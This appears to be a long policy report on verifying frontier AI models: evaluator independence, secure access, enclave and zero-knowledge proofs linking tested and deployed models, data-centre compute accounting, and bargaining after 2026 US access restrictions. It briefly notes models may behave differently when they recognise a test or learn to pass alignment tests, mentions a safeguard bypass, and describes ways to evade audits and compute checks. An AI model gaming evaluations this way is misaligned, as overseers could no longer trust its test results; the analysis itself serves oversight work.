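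The criticism about authority is correct, and a law could fix it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation that would include both embedded evaluators and separate requirements for testing and auditing. It is an outline rather than a bill. If Congress or a host country adopted it, a developer could no longer dismiss the evaluators after an unwelcome report. The law would not by itself ensure that there were enough evaluators or that they were independent enough.

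### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its own arrangement with METR shows how hard operational independence is to achieve. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. This makes sense for security, but the team could not continue its work without the company's cooperation.

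Money is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture makes money helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

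Personal ties and career prospects can also affect an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That decision counts in Goodfire's favour, but other evaluators could reasonably conclude that a developer might one day make them rich.

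Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a period before moving between audit work and the industry, in either direction. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the US board that supervises accounting firms would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. They call for urgent work on payment models that do not make auditors dependent on the companies they audit. A government could, for instance, charge every frontier developer a levy and let a public body assign the evaluators.

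Illinois has taken a more conventional route. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the state's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. This is the first of the cases here in which an American state makes outside scrutiny compulsory, but the developer still commissions the auditor. A compliance audit may also mostly check whether the company followed its rules, with little or no testing of the model. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which promotes frontier AI audits, endorsed the bill.

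### Too few people and unsettled methods

The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, note that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. That is about 15 a year from one of the best-resourced institutes in the world, and most countries that might impose a condition have no comparable body. Private evaluators are also scarce, and the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on METR.

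A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies and that legislation could turn independent verification into a profession, as happened with financial auditing. Insurers might then use the results to price AI risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors at different levels and for specific specialities, and letting smaller organisations form consortia so that no single one has to understand all of biology, hacking and corporate governance. These measures would take years. The billions from Anthropic and Accenture could add evaluators faster, but more of them would then depend on the industry.

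Hiring more evaluators also does not give them reliable methods. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that humans lose control of AI. For biological weapons, experts can at least identify the difficult steps and test them, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

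Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that many researchers can argue over it and standards can develop. This conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report. A company can fairly refuse to publish techniques for speeding up AI progress, but if only six visitors see the evidence, other researchers learn little about how to interpret the next case. Until evaluation methods improve, a government should treat an evaluator's view on loss of control as expert opinion, and could ask for a second opinion.

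### Short testing windows

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators sometimes get no access before release, sometimes less than a week, and sometimes more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the quick round of automated testing that UK AISI once described takes longer than that.

With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, find faults in those tests and run them again. The extra time also protects the developer, since a rushed evaluator may overestimate a danger. However, a longer evaluation takes up more of the company's staff time and may delay the release. Resident evaluators avoid some of that delay because they can start during training.

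For non-resident evaluators, a condition could set a minimum period that starts when the developer provides working access, not when the parties sign a contract. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators keep access to the version they tested after the company replaces it. Otherwise nobody can repeat the tests, and a developer can answer any criticism by saying that the model has changed.

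### Security risks from wider access

Each additional person with deep access to a model is another way for very valuable secrets to leak. An evaluator with an unrestricted model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a thief who stole the evaluator's notes might learn how to get past the safeguards. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another.

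Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a digital key in March and used it to access public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

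Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, studied these risks with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts and identified seven categories of risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details, and access that continues after the evaluation ends. They then rated the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from asking the model questions to working with the training data or the computers. The ratings are meant to match the protection to the access, so that a developer cannot cite the danger of handing over weights as a reason to refuse much less sensitive access. They also assign each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both.

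Some of the measures are ordinary practice in other industries. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, rooms on the company's premises for reading confidential documents, and software that lets evaluators run deep tests without receiving the weights. There are also tools that would let evaluators analyse a model without seeing its secrets, but they probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for very large models.

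They want audit trails that record which files an evaluator opened and what the evaluator did, which would help to catch a thief. But the European Commission can order a developer to switch off this kind of logging to keep the Commission's test questions secret. A reasonable compromise would be for someone other than the developer to hold the records and open them only after a suspected breach. RUSI's framework does not resolve this because it covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A host country that wanted its own institute to examine the weights would have to work out the security arrangements itself and persuade the developer that they were good enough.

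## Proving which model was tested and what a data centre runs

Suppose a government institute tests a model and writes a favourable report, and a regulator in another country approves a data centre on the basis of that report. The regulator still does not know whether the data centre runs the model that was tested. The developer might have sent the institute a weaker version, changed the model after the test, or used half the building for a project it never disclosed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a known form of this deception called "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives its customers a biased one. A mismatch can also happen by accident, if an engineer loads the wrong file.

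To rely on the evaluation report, the regulator needs a way to check that the model running at the site is the one that was tested. It also needs some account of what the site's other chips are doing, because they could be running a second model.

### From a fingerprint to a matching model

A hash function turns a file of any size, such as a model's weights, into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The string therefore identifies the file, and a developer can publish it without revealing the weights. An evaluator can put the string in the report, and anyone who later has the file can check whether it matches.

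The evaluator also has to know that the fingerprint belongs to the model that answered its questions. An evaluator testing through the developer's ordinary interface receives answers and a fingerprint, but has only the developer's word that they belong to the same model. An inspector at the data centre would have the same difficulty.

Protected hardware can help show which software a machine is running. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. The manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list to produce an attestation. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare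 the fingerprints with those of software they have examined. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders must also be able to rebuild the software from public source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise they know only that the machine is running some fixed program, not which one.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these parts into a procedure that runs from the test to the customer:

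1. The developer loads the encrypted weights into an enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. Neither side can see the other's material.
2. The enclave takes fingerprints of the weights, the code and the questions, and runs the test.
3. The enclave signs a statement that links those fingerprints to the score, and publishes it in a public log.
4. When the model goes into service, a new enclave fetches the statement and takes the fingerprint of the weights it has received. If they do not match, it stops. If they do, every answer to a customer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

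A site condition depends most on the match in step 4. An inspector could question the model as a customer would and check the statements returned with its answers. But those statements cover only the answers they come with, so this check would miss a different model that the developer could be running outside the enclaves, on other machines at the site.

### Two trials

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Amazon's enclaves run on ordinary processors, so the model produced fewer than two tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 on the AI chip. The enclave only doubled the cost, and the slow processors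 account for the rest. The paper gives a lower multiple, 21.7, but by its own prices that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on AI chips with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory. The compressed version got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full model, though a difference in how much text each could process at once may explain part of the gap. An enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the original, and they suggest that a developer could then use the full model based on the compressed model's audit. That seems risky for dangerous capabilities, because the statement doesn't prove that the two models behave alike, and the full model may be able to do things that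 the compressed one cannot.

In August 2026 Google tried the testing half of this idea on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the weights. The audit institute AVERI ran one set of questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and the Singapore AISI ran another. The test ran in an enclave, which kept each side's material hidden from the other, on an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip with this protection built in. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Anthropic and UK AISI had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with public material, so neither had secrets to protect.

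The pilot is also useful because a regulator that tested a model in an enclave could keep its questions secret without needing a power like the European Commission's to order the developer to switch off its logs.

It also left several gaps, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. The software lets each side hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Google could not easily rewrite Gemini's code to fit this rule, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system either, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves, that a cloud provider could cheat only with the chip maker's help, is less reassuring when the provider also developed the model and checks the signature itself.

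The pilot ran on a single H100, while the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but they took this figure from NVIDIA and did not measure it. In their experience, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The pilot also ended with the test results, and no later step connected the tested weights to the Gemini model that customers use.

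Customers cannot yet make that connection themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, notes that Google and Amazon both sell enclaves but that neither company's main service for renting models provides attested answers.

Enclaves also have weaknesses that matter more at a data centre than in a short test, because an owner who wanted to cheat would have the machines for years. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves, including one that tampers with the computer's memory. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, independent scientists warn that the protection would probably not withstand attacks by every state.

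### When the match breaks

A fingerprint of the weights is too strict in some ways and too lax in others. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, changes the fingerprint even if it only makes the model more polite. Compression, which developers use to make models cheaper to run, also changes it. But the fingerprint still matches if a developer gives the model a web browser, lets it run code, rewrites its standing instructions or removes a filter, because the weights stay the same. Any of these changes could make a tested chatbot considerably more dangerous.

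A better fingerprint would cover the whole system, including the software around the model, its instructions, its tools and its filters. Enclaves make this fairly easy because they already take fingerprints of the software they load. Every change would then show up, and the government would need a rule about which changes require new tests. It might look like this:

| Change | Do the weights change? | Possible response |
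| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | Yes | Signed proof of origin, and a short comparison with the tested version |
| Light fine-tuning | Yes | Repeat the tests of safeguards, which further training can weaken |
| Fine-tuning on biology, hacking or other sensitive subjects | Yes | Repeat the capability tests in that subject |
| New tools, or more computing time for each answer | No | Repeat the tests that set the model practical tasks |
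| New instructions or filters | No | Repeat the tests of safeguards |
| A large new round of training | Yes | Full evaluation |

A developer should compare each update with the last version that evaluators fully tested. If it compared each update only with the one before, it could make twenty small changes in a year without needing a new evaluation and end up with a very different model. The developer would still have to describe each change honestly, because a new fingerprint shows only that the model has changed, not what changed or how much. A regulator could check these descriptions by testing a random sample of the updates that the developer called minor.

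Such a rule would be of limited use for models that a company uses internally and changes every day. For those, having evaluators work inside the company is probably more practical than certifying the model again after every change.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers used in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to evaluate models with secret weights. The method translates the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions. For each test question, the developer then proves that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score.

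The same method can link the test to the model in service. A customer or inspector picks an answer they have received and challenges the developer to prove that the tested weights could have produced it. Nobody has to trust Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. However, the proof would confirm the score on a bad test as reliably as on a good one, so it is only as useful as the evaluation, as South and colleagues stress.

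The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes to produce one proof for a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and each token the model writes requires a separate proof. Checking the proof took less than three seconds, so the developer does nearly all the work. Later methods are much faster. Anchuri and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but they estimate that producing such proofs still typically takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the original calculation.

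Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, designed a proof system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The proofs required converting the model into whole numbers, which increased its size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. The work shows that the method can in principle extend to a large model, but Wang reported timings for only some components, not for a complete answer. The component that encodes each word's position in the text took more than five hours on a powerful desktop computer.

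A host country might care more about how a model was trained than about the answers it gives. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a way to prove that a developer trained a model as it claimed. Its estimates of proving time cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they add together timings of separate operations on artificial data and don't demonstrate the proof on a real training run.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. The provider first commits to a record of all the intermediate values in a calculation, which it cannot change afterwards. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from the answer back to the question, and checks each step against the weights of the approved model. This takes milliseconds, and in their experiments it always caught a model that behaved very differently from the approved one. But it reveals some information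 about the model, and it might miss a model that differs only slightly, which could include a version of the approved model with a little extra training in hacking.

An inspector can also save money by requesting full proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider secretly uses another model for one answer in every hundred. If an inspector challenges 300 answers at random, the chance of catching at least one from the other model is about 95%. At 15 minutes each, 300 proofs would take 75 hours of computing. The provider would have to record its answers before it knew which ones the inspector would choose.

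### What a site's records reveal

The checks described so far follow a model that the developer has declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as half the task. The other half is to check that nobody is using large amounts of computing power without declaring it, either in a known data centre or in a hidden one. They were writing about agreements between rival states and projects that use thousands of chips for months. A regulator dealing with a company has an easier job, because it can demand documents and fine people who lie.

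| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip count | The most computing the site can do | Which programs run, and what the company does elsewhere |
| Power records | When the chips are busy, and roughly how busy | What they are calculating |
| Customer declarations | Who rents how many chips, when, and for what stated purpose | Whether the stated purpose is true, and whether the customer has sublet the chips |
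| Compute accounting | Whether the declared work uses up the site's capacity | Training runs smaller than the margin of error |
| Inspection | Whether the equipment matches the paperwork, and how staff explain their work | The contents of encrypted memory, and most of what ran before the visit |

Power records are easy to collect but hard to interpret. A steady load for six weeks could come from training a model, running a popular chatbot or simulating the weather. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks that engineers could add tamper-detecting meters to existing chips, which would give a more detailed and reliable record. Even these meters could not show what a computation contains.

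Customer confidentiality makes this harder. A cloud company normally promises not to look at its customers' data, and enclaves prevent it from doing so. The encryption that kept Google from seeing the evaluators' questions would also keep a landlord from seeing which model a tenant is training. The landlord would still know the tenant's name, the number of chips, the hours of use and the electricity bill. Only the tenant could release an attestation about the model itself, so the tenant has to be the one required to provide it.

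The board describes a reporting system that works within these limits. A developer would notify the government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check that the notification existed before providing the chips, much as banks already check a customer's identity. The cloud company would not need to see the model, but it would need to know when several customers were the same developer. A developer could also avoid the system by renting chips in a country that did not take part.

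Inspectors can check more than paperwork if the tenant cooperates. They might take saved copies of the model from two points in its training, repeat the training between them on a computer they trust, and check whether the result matches the later copy. A match would support the tenant's account of that part of the training, though Baker and colleagues list detecting data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. They also recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need no new technology. These are less effective when a few loyal employees can run a hidden project by themselves than when many people must keep it secret.

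### A 100-megawatt site in numbers

A 100-megawatt (MW) site can power about 70,000 H100-class chips, assuming each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, the chips together perform about 2.9 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, in about 41 days. A 30 MW site would need about 135 days.

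Newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity. Reasonable round figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, are 2 kilowatts and 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. At the same 40% utilisation, the times fall by more than two fifths.

| Site and chips | Number of chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW, H100-class | About 71,000 | 4 days | 41 days |
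| 30 MW, H100-class | About 21,000 | 14 days | 135 days |
| 100 MW, Blackwell-class | 50,000 | 2 days | 23 days |
| 30 MW, Blackwell-class | 15,000 | 8 days | 77 days |

Both kinds of chip can process less precise, 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, so the times could nearly halve again if the developer trains with them.

Compute accounting adds up all the work that customers have declared and inspectors have verified, and compares the total with what the site could have done. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, there was no hidden run of that size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would issue a signed receipt for each job, so a company could prove there was no large hidden run without revealing what its jobs were.

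In a 90-day quarter, the 100 MW site with H100-class chips can do about 2.2 × 10^26 useful operations. Inspectors would have to account for a little more than half of those operations to rule out a hidden run of 10^26, and more than 95% to rule out a run of 10^25, the EU's threshold.

They probably cannot do the second task yet, because the site's capacity is only an estimate. If the inspectors assumed 40% utilisation but the chips worked at 45%, the site did about 2.8 × 10^25 more operations than estimated, enough for nearly three runs at the EU's threshold. Honest companies can also produce accounts that do not balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of a site's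 capacity as an open research problem. Until researchers solve it, compute accounting at a large site can expose a very large secret project but could easily miss one at the EU's threshold. A patient developer could also spread a run over several quarters to keep each quarter's remainder small.

### Why megawatts are a poor stand-in for models

Planners like megawatts because power is easy to measure and hard to hide, but a site's power indicates only how fast it can compute. The thresholds in AI law are based on the total computation used to train a model. A 20 MW site with H100-class chips would be exempt under Australia's proposed 30 MW rule, yet it could perform 10^26 operations in about 200 days.

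A developer in a hurry could split the run across several sites. Four data centres of 25 MW each have as much power as one of 100 MW, and each would be exempt. Together they would finish the same run in 41 days if connecting them caused no loss of speed, or in 51 days if the distance between them wasted a fifth of their capacity. Australia proposes to add up sites that belong to the same owner for its heavier duties, but this would not help if the four sites had different landlords. The authority would have to add up everything one *developer* rents, including abroad, and a planning department has no way of knowing that.

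The threshold is even less useful for models trained elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3's 680 gigabytes fit in the memory of 16 H100s, which need about 22 kilowatts on the assumptions above. A 30 MW threshold is more than 1,300 times that. A site that ran only a few copies of a very capable model, perhaps for a small group doing sensitive research, would stay far below it.

Each new generation of chips also lets a site below a fixed power threshold do more computation. On these figures, a 30 MW site with Blackwell-class chips does in 77 days what took 135 days with earlier chips. A government could lower the threshold every year or two, but it would then cover more and more sites that have nothing to do with frontier models.

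It makes more sense to count the operations that go into each model, wherever they take place, and to require the developer to report them. Power and chip counts would still help a regulator decide where to send inspectors. If a developer reported a run of 10^25 operations, but records from the data centres it rented showed enough chip-hours for ten times as many operations, the regulator would have a good reason to inspect.

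### What a government could require now

The simplest checks need no new technology. An evaluation report could include a fingerprint of the whole tested system, and the developer could be required to report every change to that system. The evaluator could visit the developer, fingerprint the weights in service, and compare the result with the report. Without an enclave, the evaluator would have to trust the machine that displayed the fingerprint. A developer could fake the result, but several engineers would probably have to take part, and a whistleblower channel would make that riskier. Data-centre landlords could report who their customers are, along with chip counts, hours and power use, and regulators could interview staff.

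Tests in enclaves are at the pilot stage. Google's trial suggests that a government institute could already ask for such a test when it wants to keep its questions secret and the model fits on a single chip. The institute could also ask for better terms than AVERI got, in particular that someone other than the developer verify the attestation.

Methods for proving everything that runs on tens of thousands of chips are still being researched, which is one reason why nobody can yet carry out an audit at the highest Assurance Level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research and development before governments can rely on it. Baker and colleagues expect that companies or states could get around both chip-based checks and external sensors until the research has made substantial progress. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory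 Board disagree about hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to work on evidence about AI systems that does not require unrestricted access to them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research group FAR.AI.

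A data centre approved in 2027 will probably still be operating when this research is finished. Its approval could require the operator to buy chips that support attestation of what they are running, leave space for meters and network monitors, and start using this equipment once an independent body has shown that it works. These steps should cost little during construction. Without these requirements, a later government might have to pay for the changes or persuade the operator to replace tens of thousands of chips that lack attestation.

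## Bargaining power and sovereignty after the 2026 US restrictions on model access

In 2026 the US government twice limited foreign access to American frontier models. In June it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and in September it emerged that the government had asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI. A government that makes evaluation a condition of data-centre approval or market access relies on being able to withhold something a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. Although each US restriction lasted only a few weeks, the two episodes showed that this leverage may not be enough, because a developer may be unable to keep its side of a bargain if its own government objects.

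### The June directive

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

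The department acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

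According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. This testing did not keep the model on the market. The government had not published which findings would justify withdrawing a model, so nobody could show that Fable met the standard for staying available.

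The department cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter if a technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that fear, but finds no precedent for using this power to restrict all foreigners, including those from allied countries. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and since 2009 it had consistently advised that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed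 the decision and no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the department exempted selected "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The department lifted all controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users had been without it for 19 days. Mythos 5 went to US organisations first, and MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic would coordinate with the government before giving it to more partners abroad. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government had also asked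 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Fable without warning or contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. In Britain, a Commons committee said that scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim" (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers began to look for more reliable suppliers, which could include Chinese developers of open-weight models.

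### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

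An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But excluding Britain on those grounds was odd, since UK AISI and its American counterpart had published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's hacking abilities two months earlier.

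The reports describe a request and mention no legal order. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The request had been public for 17 days by then, though Anthropic had been withholding models for longer. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither the administration nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions.

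UK AISI had no legal right to access the models, so a request from the US government was enough to stop the testing. A British statute granting that right would have given the developers a reason to refuse, but it could also have subjected them to conflicting demands from the two governments. If the US request had become an order, refusing it would have broken American law.

### Approvals in exchange for access

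Hannah Merchant's August paper for the United States Studies Centre treats the June directive as proof that Australia depends on American decisions. Merchant does not think Australia can end this dependence by building its own models. The most detailed proposal for doing so would cost up to A$5 billion over five years, while one estimate of the cost of frontier development is about US$500 billion. Merchant therefore recommends "managed dependence", in which Australia accepts its reliance on the United States but bargains for better terms. Merchant says Australia should seek models as capable as those Americans can use, and enough domestic computing power to run them for sensitive work.

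Merchant proposes three sets of negotiations. The US government would exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models, as it already exempts some defence trade from licence requirements under the AUKUS security pact. Developers would promise timely access for the Australian government and fair treatment for ordinary customers. Cloud companies would get planning approvals and grid connections if they made commitments on capacity, continuity and price. The approvals would therefore mainly secure computing power, and access to the models would depend on the other two negotiations.

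Companies cannot guarantee access to their models when their government may forbid it. If Australia had held a contract for guaranteed access in June, Anthropic would still have had to switch Fable off, even on machines in Sydney. Only an agreement with the US government could prevent this, and that might not last. The United States Studies Centre notes that Washington tied its technology deal with Britain to unrelated trade talks, which allowed it to suspend the deal as a punishment.

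### The three tests of leverage

In Merchant's account, an asset gives Australia leverage if it is critical, hard to substitute and scarce. An asset is critical if the American AI industry would face a serious bottleneck without it, hard to substitute if engineers cannot redesign the technology to avoid needing it, and scarce if the United States has few other suppliers, now or later.

Most of Australia's assets are not scarce enough to give it much bargaining power. Data centres are essential, but many countries in the region have them. Australia is better placed in neodymium and praseodymium, metals used in magnets, because Australian companies or mines account for about 68% of the processed supply projected from outside China in 2030. For gallium, which chip makers need, the share would be 32%, or 55% with a second refinery. Hosting the training of American models could also become a scarce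 service, because it requires land, energy and an unusual degree of trust.

The same test explains why Merchant favours a narrow remit for the Australian AISI. Ten governments already belong to an international network for AI evaluation, so another general-purpose institute would add little that Washington cannot get elsewhere. But few countries have the intelligence ties needed for classified tests of cyber or biological risks. Merchant wants Australia to specialise in those tests and to bring together its Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) for joint work on rival countries' models.

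A country that the United States does not fully trust would also need to make a credible threat to withhold the asset. Merchant thinks such threats make no sense for Australia, because its assets get part of their value to Washington from the alliance, which a threat would damage. Merchant instead recommends "cooperative leverage", which means becoming so useful to the United States that it would harm itself by cutting Australia off.

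The June directive gives some reason to doubt this approach. Australia was already part of AUKUS and hosted Pine Gap, a highly sensitive joint intelligence base, yet the first letter did not exempt Australia or any other ally. One hurried decision does not prove that an ally's usefulness makes no difference, and the department soon created exemptions, but it started with "trusted partners" it chose itself. Merchant's plan also still involves some withholding, since a condition on approvals works only if Australia is prepared to refuse one.

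### What an approval is worth

Australia's leverage over a cloud company's project is the amount the company would lose by taking it to the next-best site. American cloud companies have disclosed commitments of about US$16.5 billion in Australia, by the United States Studies Centre's count, but that total doesn't measure Australia's leverage. The same companies have disclosed larger commitments in India (US$36.2 billion) and Japan (US$18.1 billion), which shows that they have other places to build.

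In an invented example, a developer planning a US$5 billion data centre expects a profit of US$900 million in Australia, US$780 million in Japan or US$700 million in India. Australia's leverage is the US$120 million gap between it and Japan, or 2.4% of the investment. Independent evaluation would cost the developer US$40 million in staff time, security and delay, and discounted computing power for the government would cost it US$90 million. Australia could require either one and remain the most profitable site, but requiring both would make Japan more profitable.

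| What governments demand | Profit in Australia (US$ million) | Best profit elsewhere (US$ million) | Where the developer builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 900 | 780 | Australia |
| Australia demands evaluation | 860 | 780 | Australia |
| Australia demands discounted computing | 810 | 780 | Australia |
| Australia demands both | 770 | 780 | Japan |
| Australia demands both, and Japan demands evaluation | 770 | 740 | Australia |

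A much smaller project can give a government more leverage. If a US$1 billion data centre serves Australian banks that must keep their data in the country, no foreign site can replace it. A developer that expected US$200 million in profit would lose all of it by leaving.

A new data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, so a country that supplies power sooner can ask for more in return. A slow evaluation would reduce that advantage.

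Operators' alternatives to Australia can also change. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes those countries less attractive to many non-American operators, giving Australia slightly more leverage over those operators. But the rule largely spares companies with American headquarters, the ones Australia most wants to influence.

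The government's leverage grows once the data centre is running, if the original approval lets the government use that leverage. The developer could move its chips, but it would lose the building and the power connection, worth perhaps US$2 billion in this example. But other investors would notice if the government made new demands. The developer also has to replace its chips every few years, and each time it can put the new ones in another country.

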